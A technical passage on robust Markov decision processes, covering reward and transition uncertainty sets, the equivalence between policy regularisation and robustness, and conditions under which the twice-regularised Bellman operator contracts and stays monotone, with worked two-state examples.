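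With a 1-norm ball, the penalty is 0.1 and each state loses 0.2. With an infinity-norm ball, the penalty is 0.2 and each state loses 0.4. A deterministic policy loses 0.4 in each state under all three norms, because its action distribution has a single entry of 1, so all three norms of it are 1. For example, the policy that always takes action $a$ has nominal values $(3,\,1)$ and robust values $(2.6,\,0.6)$.

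The ball is too pessimistic if it includes rewards that the analyst knows are impossible. If rewards in this process cannot be negative, for example, only the reward of $a$ in state 1 can fall, and under the Euclidean budget the uniform policy's expected reward there drops by 0.1. The worst-case values are then $(1.35,\,0.45)$, compared with $(1.217,\,0.217)$ for the full ball.

With fixed transitions, the return is linear in the rewards, with the occupancy measure $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ as its weights. Grand-Clément points out that finding the worst return then only requires minimising a linear function over the reward set, with no need for rectangularity. The set could, for instance, have one error budget for all states. For separate balls, this calculation gives a fall in return of

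$$\sum_s\mu^\pi(s)\,\alpha_s\|\pi_s\|_q,\qquad \mu^\pi(s)=\sum_a\mu^\pi(s,a).$$

In the example, each state has a discounted visit count of 1, so the return falls by $0.141+0.141$, or about 0.283. Because the uncertainty set is rectangular, one reward function is still worst for every starting state.

The same argument covers rewards that depend on the next state. There is then one error at $s$ for each pair of action $a$ and next state $s'$, with weight $\pi(a\mid s)P_0(s'\mid s,a)$. The penalty is $\alpha_s$ times the $q$-norm of these weights. For the uniform policy in the example, the four weights are each 0.25, so their Euclidean norm is 0.5. The penalty falls from 0.141 to 0.1 because the adversary has to spread the same budget over more errors.

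### How the penalty varies with the policy

The table gives the penalty as a multiple of the radius $\alpha_s$.

| Action distribution | $p=1$, largest probability | $p=2$, Euclidean length | $p=\infty$, sum of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(0.8,\,0.2)$ | 0.8 | 0.825 | 1 |
| Uniform over 2 actions | 0.5 | 0.707 | 1 |
| Uniform over $n$ actions | $1/n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | 1 |

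For any $p$, the multiple lies between $n^{-1/p}$, for the uniform distribution, and 1, for a deterministic choice.

With an infinity-norm ball, the penalty in state $s$ is $\alpha_s$ for every policy. The adversary can lower the rewards of all actions by the full $\alpha_s$ at once, so mixing actions does not reduce the penalty.

In a 1-norm ball, $\alpha_s$ is the total amount by which the adversary can reduce the rewards in state $s$. Reducing the reward of action $a$ by one unit lowers the expected reward by $\pi(a\mid s)$, so the adversary does best by applying the whole reduction to the most likely action. The penalty doesn't depend on how the policy divides the remaining probability among the other actions. A Euclidean ball also limits the reductions jointly, but its penalty depends on the whole distribution.

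Balls of equal radius in different norms can represent different amounts of uncertainty. Suppose that each of $n$ rewards can independently be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. An infinity-norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains exactly these errors, while the smallest Euclidean ball that contains them all has radius $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. The penalty for the uniform policy is $\varepsilon$ under both balls. But the penalty for a deterministic policy under the Euclidean ball is $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, although no single reward can be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. The apparent advantage of randomising comes entirely from the shape of the ball, and is real only if large errors in several rewards at once are less plausible than a large error in one.

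The Euclidean penalty also depends on how the model represents the actions. Splitting a deterministic policy's action into two identical ones, each with probability 0.5, lowers the penalty by 29 per cent if the radius stays the same, although the process has not changed.

### Separate budgets for each action

In the sa-rectangular case, each reward has its own radius $\alpha_{sa}$, and the worst error is simply $-\alpha_{sa}$ for every action. The constraint becomes

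$$v(s)\le r_0^\pi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0^\pi(s'\mid s)\,v(s')-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\alpha_{sa}.$$

The penalty is the average of the radii, weighted by the action probabilities. If the radius is 0.3 for action $a$ and 0.1 for action $b$ in both states of the example, the penalty per step is 0.2 for the uniform policy, 0.3 for always taking $a$, and 0.1 for always taking $b$. A policy can lower its penalty by favouring actions with well-estimated rewards, but mixing actions does not in itself reduce the penalty. With equal radii, the uncertainty set is the infinity-norm ball again.

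The worst rewards are now the same for every policy, so we can subtract $\alpha_{sa}$ from each estimated reward once and then evaluate any policy as usual. This shortcut fails for a Euclidean ball because the worst reward vector changes with the action distribution. We then have to adjust the policy's expected reward instead of a fixed reward table.

### Entropy and divergence penalties as reward sets

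Many reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn a policy from experience, already subtract a function $\Omega(\pi_s)$ of the action distribution from the Bellman update. This is called policy regularisation, and its usual purposes are to keep the policy exploring or to stop it from changing too abruptly. The regularised value solves the linear system above with $c(s)=\Omega(\pi_s)$. A reward ball is therefore one way to obtain a regulariser. Derman and colleagues also worked in the other direction and looked for reward sets that reproduce three standard regularisers:

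- **Shannon entropy**, $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)$, is largest for the uniform distribution. Algorithms such as soft actor-critic add it as a bonus, so the penalty is its negative.
- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** measures how far the policy is from a reference policy $\bar\pi$.
- **Tsallis entropy**, in the form used here, is $\tfrac12(1-\|\pi_s\|_2^2)$. Algorithms add it as a bonus too.

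In their reward sets, each action's error is bounded below but not above. The adversary picks the lower bound for every action, and the average of these errors under the policy is the negative of the regulariser.

| Regulariser | Penalty $\Omega(\pi_s)$ | Lowest error allowed for action $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Shannon entropy | $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ | $-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ |
| KL divergence | $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\dfrac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\bar\pi(a\mid s)}$ | $\ln\dfrac{\bar\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$ |
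| Negative Tsallis entropy | $\tfrac12\big(\lVert\pi_s\rVert_2^2-1\big)$ | $\tfrac12\big(1-\pi(a\mid s)\big)$ |

The lower end of every interval depends on the policy. Giving each action its own interval makes the set sa-rectangular, and a fixed sa-rectangular set always gives a penalty that is linear in the action probabilities. None of the three regularisers is linear in these probabilities, so the intervals must change with the policy. Derman et al. use the same fact to explain why entropy regularisation can favour randomised policies, which a fixed sa-rectangular set never requires.

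Apart from the constant $-\tfrac12$, the Tsallis penalty equals $\tfrac12\|\pi_s\|_2^2$, which is the penalty for a Euclidean ball of radius $\tfrac12\|\pi_s\|_2$. This radius grows as the policy becomes more deterministic.

These intervals are an unusual way to describe uncertainty. For Shannon and Tsallis entropy, the lower ends are never negative, so even the worst reward is at least as high as the estimate. If the entropy bonus in the two-state example has a weight of 0.2, the uniform policy gains $0.2\ln2\approx0.139$ per step, and its regularised value is about $(1.777,\,0.777)$. This is higher than the nominal value, which could not happen if the set contained the nominal rewards. The KL intervals contain the nominal rewards only when the policy equals the reference policy.

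### When regularisation amounts to robustness

If a reward set may depend on the policy, it can reproduce any penalty. For an arbitrary function $\Omega$, let the set for $\pi$ contain a single error vector, which lowers every reward at each state $s$ by $\Omega(\pi_s)$. The worst-case value over this set is the regularised value, even if $\Omega$ favours reckless behaviour, so the equality alone is not evidence of robustness. It gives a valid bound for $\pi$, but only over rewards that may be implausible. The regularised values of two policies may also be worst cases over different sets, so comparing them does not show which policy performs better under the same uncertainty.

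For KL regularisation, however, there is a set that does not depend on the policy. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derived it from convex duality. If the divergence has weight $\tau$, the set consists of the reward errors that satisfy

$$\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-\rho_s(a)/\tau}\le1\qquad\text{for all } s .$$

The constraint contains the reference policy but not the policy under evaluation. Its link to the divergence follows from the concavity of the logarithm. For any $\rho_s$ in the set,

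$$0\ \ge\ \ln\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-\rho_s(a)/\tau}\ \ge\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\bar\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-\rho_s(a)/\tau}}{\pi(a\mid s)}=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\Vert\bar\pi_s)-\frac{\langle\rho_s,\pi_s\rangle}{\tau}.$$

Rearranging gives $\langle\rho_s,\pi_s\rangle\ge-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\Vert\bar\pi_s)$. The errors $\rho_s(a)=\tau\ln(\bar\pi(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s))$ attain this bound if the policy gives every action positive probability. If the policy never takes some action, the adversary can approach the bound by raising that action's reward without limit, but cannot attain it. Either way, the KL-regularised value is a robust value over one fixed, s-rectangular set.

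The KL intervals depend on the policy because each action has its own interval. A set that links the actions avoids this dependence. If every error is at or above the lower end of its interval, each term in the sum is at most $\pi(a\mid s)$, so the sum is at most 1. The intervals for any one policy therefore lie inside the fixed set, and together the intervals for all policies fill it. Brekelmans and colleagues noted that their set is larger. Derman and colleagues replied that a larger set may lead to more conservative solutions when the solver is approximate. With exact evaluation, both sets give the same value.

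The fixed set still leaves out many plausible errors. The exponential function is convex, so the constraint implies

$$\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid s)\,\rho_s(a)\ge0 .$$

The average reward under the reference policy cannot fall, so the adversary can lower some rewards only by raising others. The set contains no model in which every reward at a state is below its estimate, although a biased measurement could easily make all the estimates too high. For the uniform policy with a uniform reference, the KL penalty is zero, while the Euclidean ball of radius 0.2 lowers each value by 0.283.

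The two sets also differ for a policy that takes $a$ with probability 0.8 and $b$ with probability 0.2. With $\tau=0.2$ and a uniform reference, the worst-case rewards in state 1 are about $(1.906,\,0.183)$ under the KL set and about $(1.806,\,-0.049)$ under a Euclidean ball of radius 0.2. KL regularisation protects against overrating the favoured action relative to the others, while the ball also protects against overrating both.

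Brekelmans and colleagues illustrated this trade-off in a grid world where an agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the state to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. Stronger regularisation protects against larger changes but lowers the regularised value. The experiment displays the worst rewards implied by the formula, but does not show that real reward errors have this pattern.

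Leaving out the reference policy changes the guarantee. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, studied Shannon entropy with a weight of 1 over a finite number of steps. They showed that the regularised return of a policy equals its lowest expected reward over the errors that satisfy

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\ln\sum_a e^{-\rho_{s_t}(a)}\Big]\le\varepsilon .$$

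The expectation is over the states the policy visits, so this set depends on the policy. As Eysenbach and Levine explain, the adversary can see where the policy goes and make larger changes there. They state the equality for some positive $\varepsilon$, but the logarithm argument above gives it only for $\varepsilon=0$, since a positive $\varepsilon$ lowers the worst case by exactly that amount. At $\varepsilon=0$ the nominal rewards are outside the set, because an error of zero on each of the $n$ actions contributes $\ln n$ per step.

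Eysenbach and Levine conclude that entropy regularisation is not robust for the reward function used in training. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a reference policy. With a uniform reference, the entropy and KL penalties differ by the constant $\tau\ln n$ per step, so they rank policies identically but guarantee different values. The constant also explains a disagreement about whether stronger regularisation could make a policy less robust, as Eysenbach and Levine thought. A larger $\tau$ enlarges the KL set but shrinks the entropy set, $\sum_a e^{-\rho_s(a)/\tau}\le1$, which has no reference policy.

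An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), starts from an arbitrary set of reward functions. If $\pi^*$ is the policy with the best worst case over that set, then entropy regularisation with the reward $\ln\pi^*(a\mid s)$ recovers $\pi^*$. But finding this reward requires solving the robust problem first. The construction would also work for any other policy, so it provides little evidence about whether entropy regularisation produces robustness.

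Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, replaced the limit on the errors with a penalty. Their adversary may choose any bounded reward function, but the penalty grows as that function moves further from the original. They proved that the maximum regularised return equals the minimum, over all reward functions, of the maximum ordinary return plus the penalty. The policy that is optimal with regularisation is also optimal for the reward function the adversary chooses. These theorems concern optimal policies, but the duality behind the penalty also gives a bound for a fixed policy.

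For soft actor-critic, with returns multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to put them on a per-step scale, the price is

$$\tau\,\max_s\Big(\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-\rho_s(a)/\tau}-1\Big),$$

where $\bar\pi$ is uniform. The price is at most zero exactly when the errors lie in the KL set of Brekelmans and colleagues. Outside that set, a policy's return can fall below its KL-regularised return by at most the price. If every reward is 0.1 lower than estimated and $\tau=0.2$, the price is about 0.130 per step, slightly more than the actual loss of 0.1. The KL-regularised value therefore still gives a bound when all rewards are overestimated, but only after subtracting the price of that error.

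## Transition uncertainty: a penalty that depends on the value function

Unlike the reward penalty, the penalty for uncertain transitions contains the value function, which is the program's unknown. Derman and colleagues derive it for the simplest transition ball, in which the adversary may choose any error table $D_s$ with $\|D_s\|_p\le\beta_s$, even if the perturbed rows are not valid probability distributions. Allowing invalid distributions makes the formula short but causes most of its problems.

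### The penalty and its two factors

The support function of this ball at $-v\cdot\pi_s$ is $\beta_s\|v\cdot\pi_s\|_q$, where $v\cdot\pi_s$ is again the table of products $v(s')\pi(a\mid s)$. With a ball of reward errors as well, the constraint becomes

$$v(s)\le r_0^\pi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0^\pi(s'\mid s)\,v(s')-\alpha_s\|\pi_s\|_q-\gamma\beta_s\|v\cdot\pi_s\|_q .$$

For entrywise $p$-norms the last term splits. When $q$ is finite,

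$$\|v\cdot\pi_s\|_q^q=\sum_{s',a}|v(s')|^q\,\pi(a\mid s)^q=\Big(\sum_{s'}|v(s')|^q\Big)\Big(\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)^q\Big)=\|v\|_q^q\,\|\pi_s\|_q^q ,$$

and for $q=\infty$ the largest product is the product of the largest entries. The two penalties together are then

$$\|\pi_s\|_q\,\big(\alpha_s+\gamma\beta_s\|v\|_q\big).$$

Transition uncertainty therefore has the same effect as enlarging the reward radius by an amount proportional to $\|v\|_q$, the norm of the value function. Randomising the policy reduces both the reward and transition penalties by the same factor. If each state-action pair has its own radius $\beta_{sa}$, the transition penalty is $\gamma\|v\|_q\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\beta_{sa}$, so the policy affects it only through an average of the radii.

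Other norms need not split into a factor for the policy and a factor for the value function. Suppose some transitions are better estimated than others, and the analyst measures errors with a weighted 1-norm, $\sum_{s',a}w(s',a)|D_s(s',a)|$. Its dual norm is the largest value of $|v(s')|\,\pi(a\mid s)/w(s',a)$. Take two states and two actions, with weight 1 for moving to state 1 under $a$ or to state 2 under $b$, and weight 2 for the other two transitions. If $v=(1,0)$, the dual norm is 1 for always taking $a$ and 0.5 for the uniform policy. If $v=(0,1)$, it is 0.5 for both policies. The ratio between the two policies is therefore 2 for the first $v$ and 1 for the second, whereas it would be the same for every $v$ if the norm split.

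Derman and colleagues write in their main text that generalizing to an arbitrary norm only requires replacing the Euclidean norm with the dual norm. Their appendix keeps the dual norm of the whole table, which is the correct general form.

### The resulting program

The policy is fixed, so $\|\pi_s\|_q$ is a known number, and the only nonlinear term in any constraint is $\|v\|_q$. All states share this term. We can replace it with one new variable $t$ and require $\|v\|_q\le t$. A larger $t$ only tightens the other constraints, so the replacement doesn't change which vectors $v$ are feasible. With $c(s)=\gamma\beta_s\|\pi_s\|_q$, the program is

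$$\max_{v,t}\ \sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\le r_0^\pi(s)-\alpha_s\|\pi_s\|_q+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0^\pi(s'\mid s)v(s')-c(s)\,t\ \text{ for all } s,\qquad \|v\|_q\le t .$$

The norm of the ball determines the type of program.

| Ball | Condition $\lVert v\rVert_q\le t$ | Type of program |
|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | $-t\le v(s)\le t$ for all $s$ | linear, with one extra variable |
| $p=2$ | $\sqrt{\sum_s v(s)^2}\le t$ | second-order cone, with one cone constraint |
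| $p=\infty$ | $-u(s)\le v(s)\le u(s)$ for all $s$, and $\sum_s u(s)\le t$ | linear, with $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert+1$ extra variables |

A second-order cone program is a linear program that can also include constraints bounding the Euclidean length of a vector by a linear expression, and standard convex solvers can solve it. For other values of $p$, the program is still convex.

### The twice-regularised operator

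The right-hand side of the constraint defines an operator, which Derman and colleagues call the R² Bellman operator because it regularises twice, once through the policy and once through the value:

$$(T^{\pi,\mathrm{R}^2}v)(s)=(T^\pi_{P_0,r_0}v)(s)-\|\pi_s\|_q\,\big(\alpha_s+\gamma\beta_s\|v\|_q\big).$$

The ordinary evaluation operator for a policy is a fixed reward plus a linear map, and any operator $F$ of this form satisfies $F(v)+F(-v)=2F(0)$. The R² operator does not, because $v$ and $-v$ have the same norm, so the left-hand side is smaller than the right by $2\gamma\beta_s\|\pi_s\|_q\|v\|_q$. The norm also makes the update at $s$ depend on the value of every state, whereas an ordinary update uses only the values of states reachable from $s$ in one step.

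Because of the norm, one linear system no longer gives the fixed point. Two linear systems and one scalar equation do. Let $u$ be the robust value with uncertain rewards only, and let $w=(I-\gamma P_0^\pi)^{-1}c$. Any fixed point has the form

$$v=u-t\,w,\qquad\text{where } t=\|u-t\,w\|_q .$$

In the two-state process with discount factor 0.5, keep the rewards exact and give each state a Euclidean transition ball of radius 0.1. The nominal values under the uniform policy are $u=(1.5,\,0.5)$. The norm of the action distribution is about 0.707, so $c(s)$ is about 0.0354 and both entries of $w$ are about 0.0707. The scalar equation is then

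$$t^2=(1.5-0.0707\,t)^2+(0.5-0.0707\,t)^2,$$

with the solution $t\approx1.453$. The values are about 1.397 and 0.397, a loss of 0.103 in each state.

### Missing probability acts as extra discounting

For a Euclidean ball, the worst error is proportional to the table of products:

$$D_s(s',a)=-\beta_s\,\frac{v(s')}{\|v\|_2}\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\|\pi_s\|_2}.$$

If the values are positive, every entry of the adversary's perturbation is negative or zero. In the example, the adversary subtracts about 0.068 from each probability of moving to state 1 and about 0.019 from each probability of moving to state 2. Every row of the transition matrix changes from $(0.5,\,0.5)$ to about $(0.432,\,0.481)$, which sums to 0.913 instead of 1.

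The missing probability of 0.087 acts as a chance that the process stops and earns nothing more. Discounting has the same effect as a chance of stopping, so the adversary has in effect lowered the discount factor from 0.5 to about 0.456. With that discount factor and an even split between the next states, each state would lose about 0.080. So most of the loss of 0.103 comes from the missing probability, and the rest from the shift towards the worse state.

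With an infinity-norm ball of radius 0.1, the adversary subtracts 0.1 from every entry, so each row becomes $(0.4,\,0.4)$. This is equivalent to lowering the discount factor of the nominal process from 0.5 to 0.4, which accounts for the entire loss of about 0.167 in the value of each state. With a 1-norm ball of the same radius, the adversary subtracts 0.1 from the probability of moving to state 1 under one of the two actions, which lowers the value of each state by about 0.071.

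Because the Euclidean ball allows rows that don't sum to 1, the penalty depends on where the analyst puts the zero of the reward scale. Adding 10 to every reward in the example raises the values by exactly 20 under any valid transition matrix, so the loss from uncertain transitions should stay the same. With the Euclidean ball, it rises from 0.103 to about 1.91, because stopping the process now forfeits much more reward. Subtracting 1 from every reward instead makes the values negative, so the adversary lowers them further by making the process last longer. It adds probability, which brings the row sums to about 1.091, and the loss is about 0.123.

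The effect is larger over long horizons. With a discount factor of 0.99, the original rewards and a Euclidean radius of only 0.005, the values fall from 50.5 and 49.5 to about 33.9 and 32.9. Although the rows still sum to about 0.995, the effective discount factor drops to about 0.985, which is enough to remove about a third of the value.

Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, call this model of transition errors unrealistic for the same reason and correct it by requiring each row of errors to sum to zero.

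### The radius assumption: a bound for contraction

Derman and colleagues prove that the R² operator behaves like an ordinary Bellman operator if the radius is small enough. For Euclidean balls, their assumption is that some $\epsilon_s>0$ satisfies

$$\beta_s\le\min\left(\frac{1-\gamma-\epsilon_s}{\gamma\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}}\,;\ \min_{\substack{x\ge0,\ \|x\|_2=1\\ y\ge0,\ \|y\|_2=1}}\ \sum_{a,s'}x(a)\,P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,y(s')\right).$$

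*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* already contains the same assumption. The left bound ensures contraction, and the right bound ensures monotonicity.

To derive the contraction bound for any $p$, let $v_1$ and $v_2$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. The nominal updates then differ by at most $\gamma d$. By the triangle inequality, the norms of $v_1$ and $v_2$ differ by at most $\|v_1-v_2\|_q$, and a vector with $|\mathcal S|$ entries no larger than $d$ has a $q$-norm of at most $|\mathcal S|^{1/q}d$. Hence

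$$\big|(T^{\pi,\mathrm{R}^2}v_1)(s)-(T^{\pi,\mathrm{R}^2}v_2)(s)\big|\le\gamma\big(1+\beta_s\|\pi_s\|_q|\mathcal S|^{1/q}\big)\,d .$$

Since $\|\pi_s\|_q\le1$, the factor in front of $d$ is at most $1-\epsilon_s$ whenever

$$\beta_s\le\frac{1-\gamma-\epsilon_s}{\gamma\,|\mathcal S|^{1/q}} .$$

This bound also limits the row sums. The adversary can add at most $\beta_s\|\pi_s\|_q|\mathcal S|^{1/q}$ to the total probability of the policy's transition row, and the bound keeps the discount factor times this enlarged total below 1. Otherwise, the added probability could outweigh the discounting at every step, and the sum of future rewards might not converge. The permitted radius shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1 because there is less room for added probability. For $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 states, the limit is about 0.01 for $p=1$, 0.001 for $p=2$ and 0.0001 for $p=\infty$. The number of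 states matters because a ball with a larger $p$ lets more entries grow at once. With $p=1$, the whole budget can add at most $\beta_s$ to one row, however many states there are.

Clavier, Le Pennec and Geist (2023) note in *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the operator is no longer a contraction when the radius exceeds $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma|\mathcal S|^{1/q})$. They state this for sa-rectangular sets, but it also holds for a deterministic policy with a shared budget. In both cases, two constant negative vectors attain the factor derived above. A randomised policy with a shared budget allows a larger radius, because the factor contains $\|\pi_s\|_q$. In the two-state process with Euclidean balls, the limit from the paper is about 0.707, but the operator of the uniform policy remains a contraction for any radius below 1.

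The third property in the same proposition of Derman and colleagues is that adding any constant $k$ to all values raises the update by at most $\gamma k$. This is false as stated, and the proof uses the triangle inequality in the wrong direction. As a counterexample, if every state has value 1 and $k=-1$, the transition penalty disappears, so the update falls by less than the required $\gamma$. The contraction proof for a fixed policy doesn't use this property.

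### The radius assumption: a bound for monotonicity

Derman and colleagues recognise the right-hand bound as a relative of the Rayleigh quotient from linear algebra, but write that its interpretation "remains unclear". It is in fact the smallest nominal transition probability at the state. Let $m_s=\min_{a,s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)$. For any permitted $x$ and $y$,

$$\sum_{a,s'}x(a)\,P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,y(s')\ \ge\ m_s\,\|x\|_1\|y\|_1\ \ge\ m_s\,\|x\|_2\|y\|_2=m_s ,$$

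and choosing $x$ and $y$ with a single entry of 1 each, at the action and next state with the smallest probability, attains this value.

The assumption therefore requires $\beta_s\le m_s$. This monotonicity bound is the largest radius for which every perturbed table is non-negative. No entry of a perturbation can exceed the perturbation's $p$-norm in absolute value, so a radius within the bound cannot make any probability negative. With a larger radius, the adversary can make the smallest probability negative by putting the whole perturbation on that entry. Even within the bound, the perturbed rows may sum to more or less than 1.

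If any transition from $s$ is impossible under the nominal model, even under an action that the policy never takes, then $m_s=0$ and the assumption forces $\beta_s$ to be zero. Kumar and colleagues observe that many transitions are impossible in most practical problems, such as a grid world in which the agent can only move one step at a time. Even when every transition is possible, $m_s$ is at most $1/|\mathcal S|$ because each row sums to 1.

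Derman and colleagues tested their formula in a maze on a five-by-five grid, where the assumption normally allows no transition uncertainty. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a transition radius of 0.00001, the R² operator and a robust solver gave the uniform policy the same value. This is a weak test of the transition penalty. No value in the maze can exceed 10, so with a Euclidean ball the penalty can lower a value by at most about 0.0045 in total, while their convergence threshold of 0.001 allows a numerical error of up to about 0.009. When they increased the transition radius in a related experiment, in which the algorithms also chose the policy, the two methods gave different values. They attribute the gap partly to solver errors and partly to having ignored the requirement that rows be probability distributions.

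The assumption is sufficient but not necessary. For a fixed policy, only the average of the errors over its actions matters, and these averages fill a $p$-norm ball of radius $\beta_s\|\pi_s\|_q$. The operator is therefore monotone whenever

$$\beta_s\|\pi_s\|_q\le\min_{s'}P_0^\pi(s'\mid s)\qquad\text{for all } s .$$

In the two-state process with Euclidean balls, the weaker condition allows radii up to about 0.707 for the uniform policy, while the published bound allows radii only up to 0.5. The weaker condition still rules out any transition uncertainty at a state from which the policy cannot reach every state in one step.

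### What fails without monotonicity

If $v_1\le v_2$, moving from $v_1$ to $v_2$ raises the nominal update but may also raise the penalty. The monotonicity proof bounds the rise in the penalty by $\gamma\beta_s\|\pi_s\|_2\|v_2-v_1\|_2$ and uses the assumption to show that the nominal update rises by at least as much. Without the assumption, this step fails. A feasible vector still satisfies $v\le T^{\pi,\mathrm{R}^2}v$, but applying the operator to both sides no longer preserves the inequality, so the argument that every feasible vector lies below the fixed point also fails. The contraction bound still guarantees a unique fixed point.

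A process with one action and two absorbing states shows that this can change the answer. The reward is 1 per step in both states and the discount factor is 0.5, so the nominal value of each state is 2. Each state has a Euclidean ball of radius 0.2, which satisfies the contraction bound but not the monotonicity bound, because the smallest transition probability is 0.

- **The fixed point** of the R² operator is about 1.559 in each state.
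- **The program** also accepts the vector $(0,\,5/3)$, whose second entry is about 1.667. Lowering the value of state 1 shrinks the norm, which relaxes the constraint at state 2, although the nominal process never moves from state 2 to state 1. With starting weights of 0.05 and 0.95, this vector has an objective of about 1.583, so the fixed point isn't the program's solution.
- **The worst case over the ball** is different again. Changing the row of state 2 from $(0,\,1)$ to $(-0.16,\,0.88)$ uses exactly the permitted radius and gives state 2 a value of 1.5.

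Because of the negative entry, the value of state 2 falls as the value of state 1 rises. To lower the value of state 2, the adversary therefore keeps the value of state 1 high, which conflicts with minimizing the value of state 1. No single model minimizes both values, so the combined worst model from the general proof is no longer worst for every starting state.

Any vector that the program accepts is still a lower bound on the robust value over valid models, whether or not the radius assumption holds. If the analyst restricts the uncertainty set to valid transition matrices, separately for each state, the resulting robust Bellman operator $T^{\pi,\mathcal U}$ is monotone and a contraction at any radius. The restricted set is smaller, and a minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower, so $T^{\pi,\mathrm{R}^2}v\le T^{\pi,\mathcal U}v$ for every $v$. Any accepted vector therefore satisfies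 $v\le T^{\pi,\mathcal U}v$, which gives the bound.

However, the bound can be far too low. In the process above, both states give a reward of 1 at every step, so the value is 2 under every valid transition matrix. The fixed point is 22 per cent lower than the true value.

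## Keeping the perturbed probabilities valid

The unrestricted ball contains transition rows that do not sum to one and rows with negative entries. Requiring each row to sum to one keeps the penalty in closed form and makes it unaffected by adding a constant to every reward. Also requiring nonnegative entries gives the exact worst case, but computing it takes a short algorithm instead of a formula.

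### Errors that sum to zero

If the nominal row and the perturbed row both sum to one, the errors between them sum to zero. Kumar and colleagues added this condition to the ball. For a single state-action pair with radius $\beta$, the adversary then solves

$$\min_x\ \langle x,v\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x\|_p\le\beta,\qquad \sum_{s'}x(s')=0 .$$

Because the errors sum to zero, subtracting a constant $\omega$ from every value leaves the inner product unchanged. Hölder's inequality therefore gives a bound for every $\omega$:

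$$\langle x,v\rangle=\langle x,v-\omega\mathbf 1\rangle\ \ge\ -\beta\,\|v-\omega\mathbf 1\|_q .$$

The tightest bound comes from the constant that makes the norm smallest. It is $-\beta\,\kappa_q(v)$, where

$$\kappa_q(v)=\min_{\omega}\|v-\omega\mathbf 1\|_q$$

is the centred norm of the value function.

The adversary can reach this bound. For $1<p<\infty$ and values that are not all equal, let $y=v-\omega\mathbf 1$ with the minimising $\omega$. The errors that give equality in Hölder's inequality are proportional to $-\mathrm{sign}(y(s'))\,|y(s')|^{q-1}$, so they sum to zero if $\sum_{s'}\mathrm{sign}(y(s'))|y(s')|^{q-1}=0$. This equation is the first-order condition for minimising $\|v-\omega\mathbf 1\|_q^q$ over $\omega$, so the minimising $\omega$ satisfies it. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, reach the same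 result with a Lagrangian, in which the multiplier of the zero-sum condition corresponds to $\omega$.

Three norms have simple forms. The last column evaluates them for the values $(10,4,0)$, with the ordinary norm $\|v\|_q$ in brackets.

| Ball | Best constant $\omega$ | $\kappa_q(v)$ | Worst errors | For $(10,4,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | midpoint of the highest and lowest values | half the range | move $\beta/2$ from the highest-valued state to the lowest | 5 (10) |
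| $p=2$ | mean | root of the summed squared deviations from the mean | proportional to the deviations, with the sign reversed | 7.12 (10.77) |
| $p=\infty$ | median | sum of the top half minus sum of the bottom half | subtract $\beta$ from every state in the top half and add $\beta$ to every state in the bottom half | 10 (14) |

With an odd number of states, the middle value belongs to neither half. Kumar and colleagues call $\kappa_q$ the "q-variance", but for $q=2$ it is the standard deviation of the values across states multiplied by $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$. $\kappa_q$ weights every state equally, however unlikely the transition to that state is.

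In the s-rectangular model, the adversary also decides how to divide the budget $\beta_s$ among the actions. If action $a$ gets a share $\beta_a$, the expected next value falls by $\pi(a\mid s)\,\beta_a\,\kappa_q(v)$, and the $p$-norm of the shares can be at most $\beta_s$. Applying Hölder's inequality to the shares gives a largest total fall of $\beta_s\|\pi_s\|_q\,\kappa_q(v)$. With uncertain rewards included, the constraint at $s$ is

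$$v(s)\le r_0^\pi(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0^\pi(s'\mid s)\,v(s')-\|\pi_s\|_q\big(\alpha_s+\gamma\beta_s\,\kappa_q(v)\big).$$

With separate budgets, the transition penalty is $\gamma\,\kappa_q(v)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\beta_{sa}$. In both cases, the only change from the unrestricted ball is that $\kappa_q(v)$ replaces $\|v\|_q$. The centred norm $\kappa_q(v)$ is never larger than $\|v\|_q$, because the minimisation over $\omega$ includes $\omega=0$.

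### Why the reward scale no longer matters

Adding a constant $k$ to every value leaves $\kappa_q(v)$ unchanged, because $\omega$ can rise by $k$ as well. So if $v$ satisfies all the constraints with equality and every reward then rises by $k$, $v+\frac{k}{1-\gamma}\mathbf 1$ satisfies the new constraints with equality. The left-hand side of each constraint rises by $k/(1-\gamma)$. The right-hand side rises by the same amount, $k$ from the reward plus $\gamma k/(1-\gamma)$ from the next value, because the penalty stays the same. The nominal values also rise by $k/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss from uncertainty does not change.

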